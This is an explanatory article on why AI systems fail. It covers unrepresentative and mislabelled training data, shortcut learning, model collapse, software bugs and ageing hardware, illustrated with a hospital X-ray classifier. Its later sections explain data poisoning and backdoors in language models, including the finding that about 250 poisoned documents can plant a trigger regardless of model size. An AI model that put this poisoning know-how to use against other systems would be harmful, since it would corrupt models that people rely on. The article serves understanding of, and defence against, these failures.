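# Causes of vulnerability in AI systems: faulty or poisoned training data, outdated software and failing hardware

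## What an AI system depends on and what makes it vulnerable

A vulnerability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a weakness that lets an accident or an attacker make the system fail. Some weaknesses, such as outdated software and worn-out chips, are common to all computing. Others come from the way modern AI systems acquire their behaviour. For example, a system that distinguishes healthy lungs from diseased ones in X-rays uses rules that a training procedure worked out from examples, not rules that a programmer wrote. Gaps or falsehoods in the examples become defects in the finished system, and reading the program code will not reveal them.

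An AI system depends on its training data, its algorithms and software, and its hardware. Each can fail on its own, and a weakness in one can determine how much damage a weakness in another does.

### From data to an answer

A hospital might want software that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "needs attention". The developer first collects old X-rays, each labelled with a radiologist's verdict. People and scripts then clean the collection by deleting duplicates, converting file formats and removing unreadable scans. Developers of large general-purpose models do the same with an immense number of examples from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes this stage as labour-intensive and lists filters for harmful content, duplicates and private data among the usual tools.

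The model is a long series of calculations. An image classifier, for example, takes in an image as a grid of numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers of simple units, and produces a score for each label. The multipliers are called weights, and a model may have millions or billions of them. They usually start at random values, so the model's first guesses are no better than chance.

To improve the guesses, the training program needs a number for how bad they are. That number is the loss. For a classifier, a common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the correct label got 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it got only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Over a training set of *n* images, the program works with the average:

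*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

At each step, the program computes for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of images. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The formula shows two of the ways data can cause problems. It has no term for whether a label is correct, so a wrong label affects the weights just as a correct one does. A type of image that makes up one thousandth of the collection also supplies only one thousandth of the terms in the average, so a model can reach a low loss while handling that type badly.

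Few hospitals have enough images to train a model from random weights, so their supplier will more often take a model that another company has already trained and train it further. The first stage of training, on a very large general corpus, is called pretraining. For leading models it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is the later training on smaller, chosen data that shapes the model's behaviour; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model trained further on a large corpus of radiological images. The hospital therefore inherits any effects the pretraining data had on the weights, and it usually cannot inspect those data because few developers publish them in full.

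When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, which is little more than a very long list of numbers. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. A program on the hospital's computer loads the file into memory and passes the numbers to a chip, which uses them to compute a label for a new X-ray. The program then displays the label. The weights normally stay the same until somebody retrains or replaces the model. Some developers do this regularly, or connect the model to a database of recent facts. If nobody does, the model continues to reflect its original training data even after the hospital buys new scanners.

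Besides the model, the radiologist uses an image viewer, drivers, an operating system and a workstation, and any of these can break even if the weights file is perfect.

### Fault, error and failure

Suppose this workstation is ten years old. One of its memory cells has worn out and no longer holds its value reliably, and a stored 0 turns into a 1. The worn cell is a fault, or defect. It held part of a weight, which now has the wrong value. This wrong internal state is an error. Later, the system uses the altered weight to analyse an X-ray of a partly collapsed lung, and the screen shows "normal, 97%". The error has now led to a failure, which is wrong behaviour that a user sees.

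When a worn memory cell flips a bit and the error affects the system, the vulnerability is the lack of error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect such flips and repair some of them.

These terms come from the engineering of dependable computers. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published them in their present form in 2004, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, after work that began with a joint committee in 1980. They define a vulnerability somewhat more narrowly than everyday usage does, as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. They compare a break-in to a burst of radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. In the hospital, an intruder can likewise use a known hole to replace the weights file if the old workstation's operating system no longer receives security fixes. The hole is the vulnerability, the false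 weights are the error, and the radiologist sees the same "normal, 97%" as before.

Most faults never cause a visible failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until something activates it, and an error latent while no signal reports it. The program may overwrite a damaged number before using it, or may not need that number for the images it receives. Redundancy, whether planned or not, can also keep an error from affecting the output. A neural network has plenty of redundancy because many weights contribute to each score, so a slight change in one often leaves the label unchanged. A year without visible failures is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no faults.

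Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a dormant fault in the software that serves the company's language model Claude. In December 2024 engineers found that this software occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had masked. A routine that quickly picks out the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

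### Accident or attack, early or late

What anyone can do about a fault depends largely on whether somebody meant harm and when the fault arose. A developer can find an accidental gap in the data by counting images of each type, but an attacker will choose examples that the count won't reveal. Tests before launch can catch existing defects but not ones that develop years later.

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including malice and the phase of the system's life. These would allow 256 combinations if all were possible, and they consider 31 of them likely. They call a fault "deliberate" whenever it results from an intended decision that turned out wrong, for instance one made to save money. But in the table below, "deliberate" means intended to do harm, so knowingly buying too little memory counts as an accidental cause.

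| Cause | Accidental or deliberate | When it arises | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | Accidental | From the start | Few training images from portable X-ray machines |
| Poisoned data | Deliberate | From the start, or at a later retraining | An outsider slips altered images into the training set |
| Outdated model | Accidental | Grows with time | New scanners and patients, old weights |
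| Unpatched software | Accidental neglect, which attackers exploit | Grows with time | An operating system past its last security fix |
| Ageing chips | Accidental | Grows with time | Worn memory and processor circuits |
| Scarce resources | Accidental, often a saving | From the start; worse as models grow | Too little memory for the full model |

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Ageing chips can cause silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal. When memory is scarce, engineers often use quantisation, storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits and accepting some loss of precision.

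The categories overlap more than the table's cells suggest. Neglect leaves a workstation unpatched, for example, but it may take an intruder to cause a failure. There are also few records of the causes that grow with time. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) reviewed the data sets available for studying AI reliability in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. They found that degradation data, which track gradual decline and are common in the study of tyres or machinery, had not yet appeared in their field. Engineers may therefore understand how an AI system as a whole decays without being able to measure how fast.

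*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts real incidents in a similar way. It divides cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, into 29 groups of vulnerability under seven headings. Training-data poisoning (31 incidents) and manipulated or noisy labels (20) fall under input and data. Drift after deployment (13), a change over time in a model's inputs or in the right answers to them, falls under infrastructure and life cycle. These counts should be read with caution, because the paper describes a mapping of more than 1,200 incidents but the counts in its table add up to 624.

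None of the 29 groups mentions hardware, probably mainly because the database draws largely on news reports, and journalists rarely learn that a bad chip produced a wrong answer. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which uses operators' records of production incidents in services that run trained models, has categories for faulty machines and capacity shortages, for invalid weights, and for exhausted resources and memory leaks. However, when several factors contributed to an incident, the reviewers counted only the one mentioned first in the incident's summary, so their totals don't show how often causes combine.

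*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closest to the two axes of the table. It classifies risks by intent and by whether they arise before or after deployment, and also by whether a human or an AI system caused them. Other catalogues sort by the harm done. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, consider it useful to keep both kinds of classification, because they describe different aspects of the same event. The cause matters more for prevention. A missed collapsed lung does the same harm whether a worn memory cell or an intruder caused the error, but replacing the memory only helps with the worn cell.

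### Why the failures are hard to notice

A spreadsheet program that opens a damaged file will often crash or display a warning, but a classifier with a damaged weight usually still produces a label and a percentage. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a content failure, because the information is wrong, and an unsignalled failure, because no warning comes with it. Learned systems are especially prone to failures of this kind. An accounting program can check that two columns balance, but a hospital has no comparable rule for checking the label on a new X-ray, which is why it needs the model.

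That leaves the radiologist as an imperfect safeguard. People tend to trust automated systems without enough scrutiny, and a long run of correct labels encourages this automation bias. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists automation bias, unclear escalation paths and weak control of changes among the human conditions that influence whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

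Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) found that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent, meaning that neither monitoring nor evaluation flagged them. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, the sample is small, and the selection of incidents could distort the share in either direction. The sample excludes failures that nobody discovered, and it probably includes few that an alarm caught within minutes, because those seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

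The mechanism that Bajaj describes is more convincing than the percentage. A measurement is "blind" to a failure if it gives the same values as it would for a healthy system and no other signal reveals the difference. Even the loss can be blind. In TRL, an open-source library for post-training, one line of code mistakenly used an average over a whole text where the calculation needed a separate value for each word or word fragment. The loss fell as expected, although the program was computing the wrong weight adjustments. Nobody noticed the mistake until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

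Anthropic had a similar experience with a model already in use. Besides the bug that the workaround had hidden, its engineers found a routing fault that sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. The fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. After a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints from users prompted the investigation, but they were confusing because many other users saw nothing wrong.

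An average test score can hide a high error rate on a small group of cases. Suppose a hospital tests its X-ray classifier on 10,000 images, of which 100 come from portable machines. The model mislabels 2% of the ordinary images, or 198, and 40 of the 100 portable ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.6%. If it had handled the portable images as well as the rest, its accuracy would have been 98.0%, and few buyers would ask about a difference of 0.4 points. Yet portable machines serve the patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room. A separate score for each type of machine would reveal the problem, provided that someone had recorded which machine took each image and that the test set contained enough portable images to give a reliable score.

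## Missing, biased and mislabelled training data

The averaging that hides a weak group in a test score also operates during training, where it affects what the model learns. Suppose that 95% of a hospital's cases belong to group A and 5% to group B. Training then minimises

*L* = 0.95 × *L*(A) + 0.05 × *L*(B)

where *L*(A) and *L*(B) are the average losses within the two groups. A change in the weights that lowers *L*(A) by 0.01 reduces the total even if it raises *L*(B) by 0.18. The total falls whenever the loss in group B rises by less than 19 times the fall in group A.

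If the finished model is right on 97% of group A and 60% of group B, 10,000 cases give these results:

| Group | Cases | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,500 | 97% | 9,215 | 285 |
| B | 500 | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 95.15% | 9,515 | 485 |

Overall accuracy is 95.15%, but group B accounts for 5% of the cases and 41% of the errors. A developer who watches only the overall figure has little reason to fix this, because raising group B's accuracy from 60% to 90% would add 1.5 points, the same gain as raising group A's from 97% to about 98.6%.

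A very large network can avoid the trade-off during training because it has enough weights to fit nearly every example in both groups, but the gap then appears on new cases. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that such networks can have a low training loss on their worst group and a much higher test loss, unless the developer uses strong regularisation. If a group has only a few hundred examples, the network can memorise them without learning a rule that works for new patients.

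### Cases missing from the data

If a group is absent from the training data, its term disappears from the formula, and training does not favour weights that handle the group well. The model will still produce an answer. A typical classifier divides all of the probability among the labels it was trained on, so it assigns one of those labels even to an X-ray unlike any in the training set.

Language models have the same difficulty with rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as heavily skewed, with a few facts appearing very often and most appearing rarely. The survey concludes that common evaluations hide how badly models handle the rare ones.

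*Anchored Decoding* (2026) measured this with biographies. The researchers grouped people by how often they are mentioned, asked Llama 3.1 70B (a model with 70 billion weights) for a biography of each, and scored the share of correct claims. They held the model's output close to that of a far smaller model. As they loosened this constraint, accuracy rose in every group until it matched that of the large model alone, which was substantially lower for rarely mentioned people. The small model did poorly on every group, which suggests that a bigger model helps most where the data are already plentiful.

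Models that perform similarly on common cases can also differ on rare ones. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of grammar and meaning, scores differed much more between model designs on rare words than on common ones. A buyer who compares models on common cases may therefore learn little about how they handle rare ones.

### Cues that work only in the training data

A model can lower its training loss by using any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease. If that cue no longer predicts the label at the hospital using the model, the model has learned a shortcut.

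The best-known example is from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with others from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking the images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave 0.861, because about 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai.

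A neural network could easily use this cue. One that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from either source. Their pneumonia model scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where knowing the hospital no longer helped. On images from Indiana it scored 0.815.

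Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so that last score is uncertain. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on data from those two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on their data but no better in Indiana.

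Current models use subtler shortcuts. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease to normal X-rays and compared models' predictions before and after. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for others. Even in Ark+, which relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may be justified, because radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images edited to show something else. That would not explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

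Training on pairs of real and edited images reduced the problem. The AUC for fluid in the lungs rose from 0.766 to 0.901 on new NIH images and from 0.702 to 0.762 on images from another source. However, the editing added only one disease to each image, and the retrained model tended to underestimate a finding when another was present.

Shortcuts can be most harmful to the patients who most need the model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut for a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a model that recognises the drain does well on patients already diagnosed and may miss untreated ones. The same paper cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no network design performed consistently well when the hospital changed, so switching designs is unlikely to solve the problem.

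### Wrong labels

Random labelling errors can do little damage. If 10% of the labels on a large set of similar pneumonia images are wrong at random, the loss is lowest when the model gives pneumonia a probability of 90%, so the model is less confident but still picks the right label. Systematic errors do more harm. Hospitals often obtain labels from a program that reads radiologists' reports, as Zech and colleagues did for Mount Sinai. If the program misreads a common phrase, every image whose report contains that phrase gets the same wrong label, and the model learns to repeat the mistake.

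Wrong labels in the test set also matter, because developers rely on it to find the other defects. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. A model flagged examples whose labels looked improbable, and five paid workers judged each one selected for checking. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the examples that the model had not flagged.

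They also found that most of the errors were systematic, and that larger models reproduced them more closely. Correcting the labels did not change the models' rankings. But if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet had been 6% larger, a small network called ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the correct labels.

The true error rate in ImageNet is probably about twice the 2021 figure. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two independent rounds of human relabelling and found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong in one round and 15.7% in the other. The two rounds disagreed on 14% of the images, so some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a correct label. The errors were concentrated among images that seemed difficult. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. A developer who builds a harder test from a model's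 failures will therefore include many mislabelled images.

Faulty answer keys can also make a good model look bad. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six sets of questions used to test language models. In a set of 50 questions on condensed matter, they corrected the question or its reference answer in 29 cases and dropped one question. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but that comparison is weaker because the corrected version kept only 116 of 202 questions.

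Labelling errors spread when builders of new tests copy old ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some errors to the original sources and warned that they also enter the training data of reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. One reward model matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models, possibly because it was trained on them.

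### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still record the wrong quantity. Health systems in the United States chose patients for extra care using a commercial tool that predicted each patient's future medical spending as a proxy for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that the tool gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, replacing the proxy could have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

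More data of the same kind would only have improved the predictions of spending. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so reporting accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the label would also have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

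Comparing several candidate labels helps to reveal bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers from each group, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the biased label. The comparison needs few patients, but somebody must define and record a measure closer to patients' needs.

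### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even accurate data may not determine which of many possible models training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. Which model it returns then depends on small details such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights. The data from Zech's hospitals contained a cue that any model could use to improve its score on new data from those hospitals. Models from an underspecified procedure, however, can have different weaknesses even when they score equally well on data from the same source.

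D'Amour and colleagues trained the same ImageNet classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images was not a useful predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

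They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on familiar cameras but not on the new one. A hospital that later bought such a camera could not tell from the original test report whether its copy of the model would work well with it.

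Changing the random seed affects some newer models more than others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) repeated the final training of four chest X-ray models with three new seeds. Two models' scores hardly changed. A third model, CheXWorld, had scored an AUC of 0.616 with its original seed and averaged 0.579 with the new ones. Differences of this size matter when a developer claims one model beats another, and *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes including seed-to-seed variation in the calculations behind such claims.

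The remedy is to train several copies of the model and test each under the conditions in which it will be used. Developers can often afford to repeat post-training, but usually not months of pretraining.

### Training on the output of other models

Developers short of real data often train on model-generated text or images. They may also do so unknowingly, because generated material has entered the web and medical records. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to "model collapse", its term for the result of repeatedly training models on generated data.

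Rare cases disappear first, and random sampling alone is enough to cause this. Suppose one report in 1,000 mentions a certain fracture, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 reports to train the next model. The chance that none mentions the fracture is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the fracture to learn from, and neither will later models trained only on its reports. A finding that appears in one report in ten is almost certain to survive. Language models also tend to overuse frequent words, which speeds up the loss.

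He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generations of models on AI-generated medical text. Each generation started from the same pretrained model and learned only from the previous generation's reports. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample, and the vocabulary of the radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. In another experiment, the models saw real X-rays but learned from generated reports. The rate of reports that declared "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

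The loop was more extreme than anything a hospital is likely to do, because no new human-written reports entered it. The paper also gives contradictory figures for collapsed lungs, so the direction of its results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) disputes the gloomier forecasts on similar grounds. Many experiments replace all the data at each generation. If developers instead keep the real data and add generated data, the error need not grow without limit, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) supports this for models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but shows that others can collapse even when the data accumulate.

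He and colleagues tested mixtures of real and generated data using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words at each step, so lower is better. On real medical text, their fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 211.5 without real training data, 8.2 with 25% real data and 6.2 with 75%. Perplexity alone made the results look better than they were, because the random mixture with 25% real data produced a vocabulary of only 43 words. They suggest that at least 50–75% real data may be necessary. Generating five times as many reports worsened perplexity to 346.6. Prevention requires hospitals to label generated reports and keep enough verified human ones for every later retraining.

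### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for a missing group is to collect more examples from it, but random collection is inefficient. If group B makes up 5% of patients, finding one more patient from it takes about 20 new patients. Targeted collection is faster, as long as the new source does not introduce a shortcut. The pneumonia model was trained on images from two hospitals instead of one, and it used the difference between them as a cue. Balancing the rates of disease across the hospitals would remove that cue, but usually requires discarding many usable images.

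Reweighting makes some existing examples count for more. In the two-group example, multiplying each group B case by 19 gives both groups equal influence on the loss. It also makes one wrong label in group B count as much as 19 in group A. A stricter method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the larger of *L*(A) and *L*(B) instead of their average. It requires a group label for every training example, and the groups must be chosen correctly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has many wrong labels, the model may fit those errors to equalise the losses. The protection can also weaken when the composition of the minority group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one existing method's accuracy on its worst group fell by about 34.7% under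 such a change.

Scoring each group separately, as with portable X-ray machines, does not fix the model, and the main difficulty is that it requires a larger test set. A random sample of 1,000 patients contains about 50 from group B, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to about 4 points takes 500 cases from group B, which would require a random sample of about 10,000 patients. Grouping patients may also require sensitive information, such as their race.

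Checking labels takes a lot of work if experts review every item. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred language model, reduced this work for its test questions by reviewing only those that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. Three other models then examined each of these questions. This method finds many errors with less work, but it misses any question whose recorded answer is wrong if all the models agree with that answer.

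### How gaps help an attacker

An attacker who wants a model to learn something false has to outweigh only the correct examples on that subject, which may be a small part of the training set. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on programs that generate images from text. These programs train on billions of images, but typically only thousands relate to any one concept. With fewer than 100 altered images, the researchers could control what the image generator SDXL produced for a chosen prompt.

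The averaging that neglects group B also helps to conceal an attack on it. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) showed how to make a model misclassify the ordinary members of one chosen group. If that group makes up 1% of the test set, misclassifying every member lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can stop such attacks.

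Some groups are much easier to target with poisoned data than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compared the loss of a normal model with that of a model that gets the chosen group wrong, and found that the difference was closely related to the attack's success. For a small group that difference can be tiny, because its members contribute so few terms to the average loss. The correct model then fits the clean data only slightly better than the faulty one, so a few false examples can be enough for training to produce the faulty model instead.

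## How a small number of poisoned examples changes a model

Data poisoning lets an attacker influence a model without access to its weights or training code, because training lowers the loss on poisoned examples just as it does on others.

Some poisoned data just makes a model worse overall. If an attacker adds enough nonsense to a language model's training text, the model predicts ordinary text less well, and a routine test can show the decline. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored X-ray classifier might be right about every image except those with a small mark in one corner, which it labels "normal". The hospital's test images don't have this mark, so the test scores don't change.

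Researchers measure the size of an attack by the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) or their share of the training data (the poison rate). As models and their training sets grow, an attacker who needs a certain rate must produce more poisoned documents, but a larger training set gives no protection against an attack that needs only a certain count.

### Poison that lowers general quality

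When poisoned examples make up a share ε (epsilon) of the training data, the training program minimises

*L* = (1 − ε) × *L*(clean) + ε × *L*(poison)

This is the same weighted average as for two groups of patients, with the poisoned examples as the small group. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, the clean loss is *w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0, and the poison loss is (*w* − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1. The mixed loss is then lowest at *w* = ε, where the clean loss is ε², so doubling the poison rate quadruples the clean loss. For example, the clean loss is 0.0001 at a poison rate of 1% and 0.0004 at a rate of 2%.

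The square arises because the weight moves by an amount proportional to ε, but the clean loss is nearly flat around its lowest point. A small move therefore costs very little. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove the same result for models with any number of weights. To a close approximation, the damage to clean performance is

½ ε² *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *G* *H*⁻¹ *g*

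Here *g* is the slope of the poison loss at the minimum of the clean loss, *H* is the curvature of the clean loss at that point, and *G* is the curvature of the test loss. The proof requires smooth loss functions and training that reaches the minimum of the mixed loss. The clean loss must also rise in every direction from its minimum, and the test loss must have zero slope there.

Under these conditions, a developer who removes nine tenths of the poison removes about 99% of the damage.

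### Why language models depart from the square law

Halder and colleagues tested how closely real language models follow this rule. They pretrained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text and inserted poisoned documents at known rates. In one version the documents taught the model to produce random text after a trigger, and in another to switch to French. The researchers compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text (lower is better) with that of a clean model that had the same design and training schedule.

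The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *C* × ε^*a*, where *C* is a constant, but the exponent *a* was not a whole number. According to the paper, *a* started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

The exponent determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth of its original value cuts the damage to a hundredth when *a* is 2, to about a thirtieth when *a* is 1.5, and to a tenth when *a* is 1. If the exponent is below 2, cleaning the data helps less than it would under the square law.

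If the loss is smooth and the model is fully trained, only whole-number powers of ε are possible, so at least one condition of the proof must fail in these models. An exponent of 1 is easy to explain if the test data differ somewhat from the training data. The test loss then still slopes where training ends, so a small shift in the weights raises it by an amount proportional to ε.

The proposed explanation for fractional exponents is that training stops before the model has finished learning. Training settles quickly in directions where a change in the weights alters the loss sharply, and slowly where the loss is almost flat. A direction with curvature λ settles in a time of about 1/λ, so the weights may still be moving along a very flat direction when training ends. If such directions are common enough, so that the distribution of 1/λ is heavy-tailed, some remain unsettled however long the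 developer trains.

As the training time *T* grows, the part of the clean data that the model has yet to learn shrinks in proportion to *T*^−β. The shift the poison causes grows in proportion to *T*^γ, because it builds up in the flat directions, where the clean data constrain the model least. When the two effects balance, the damage is proportional to ε^(2β/(β + γ)). With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 1.5. As β becomes very large, the exponent moves back toward 2.

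This account is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of one model with 168 million weights and found signs of a heavy tail, but they also had to assume that their training runs ended near the balance point. Their exact results for fractional exponents apply to a much simpler model. It is a regression in which each example carries information about only one feature and a cap limits the influence of extreme values. The exponent in this model depends on how many clean examples each feature has. In one case, it is 1 if every feature has many clean examples. It is 0.5 if each has only a few, because a single poisoned example can then outweigh all the clean ones for its feature.

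### Why the count can matter more than the rate

Clean training data almost never contain the trigger, so they seldom correct what the model has learned about it from the poisoned examples.

Suppose the one-weight model gains another weight, *v*, that affects the output only when the trigger is present. The clean loss is still *w*². The poison loss is now (*v* − 1)², where *v* = 1 means that the backdoor works fully. The training program minimises

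*L* = (1 − ε) × *w*² + ε × (*v* − 1)²

For any ε above zero, the lowest point is *w* = 0 and *v* = 1. There, the backdoor is complete and the clean loss has not risen. The square law does not apply because the clean loss is flat along *v*.

A low poison rate could still slow the learning. Suppose that the program processes one example at a time, that each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between *v* and 1, and that clean examples do not change *v*. After *n* poisoned examples, the gap is 0.99ⁿ of its original size, which is 37% after 100 poisoned examples, 8% after 250 and less than 1% after 500. The number of clean examples in between does not affect the gap.

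This explanation is not a proof, and its 1% figure is invented. A real network has no weight reserved for the trigger, so clean examples also adjust weights that the backdoor uses, and may weaken it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention another possible reason in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could compensate for the larger amount of clean data they train on. Experiments that vary the amount of clean data while keeping the model's size fixed can help separate the two explanations.

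### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research measured attacks on pretraining by the share of the data that was poisoned. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poisoned text. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and 0.1% of that is 260 million. If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

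Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

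The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed in every configuration with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four model sizes with 250, and perplexity then rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked even when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

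In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full training set contained 250 or 500. In the runs with 500, the models had read about half as much clean text by then. The smaller models also changed after a similar number of poisoned documents whether the amount of clean data was halved, unchanged or doubled. Model size was fixed in that comparison, so faster learning by larger models cannot explain the result.

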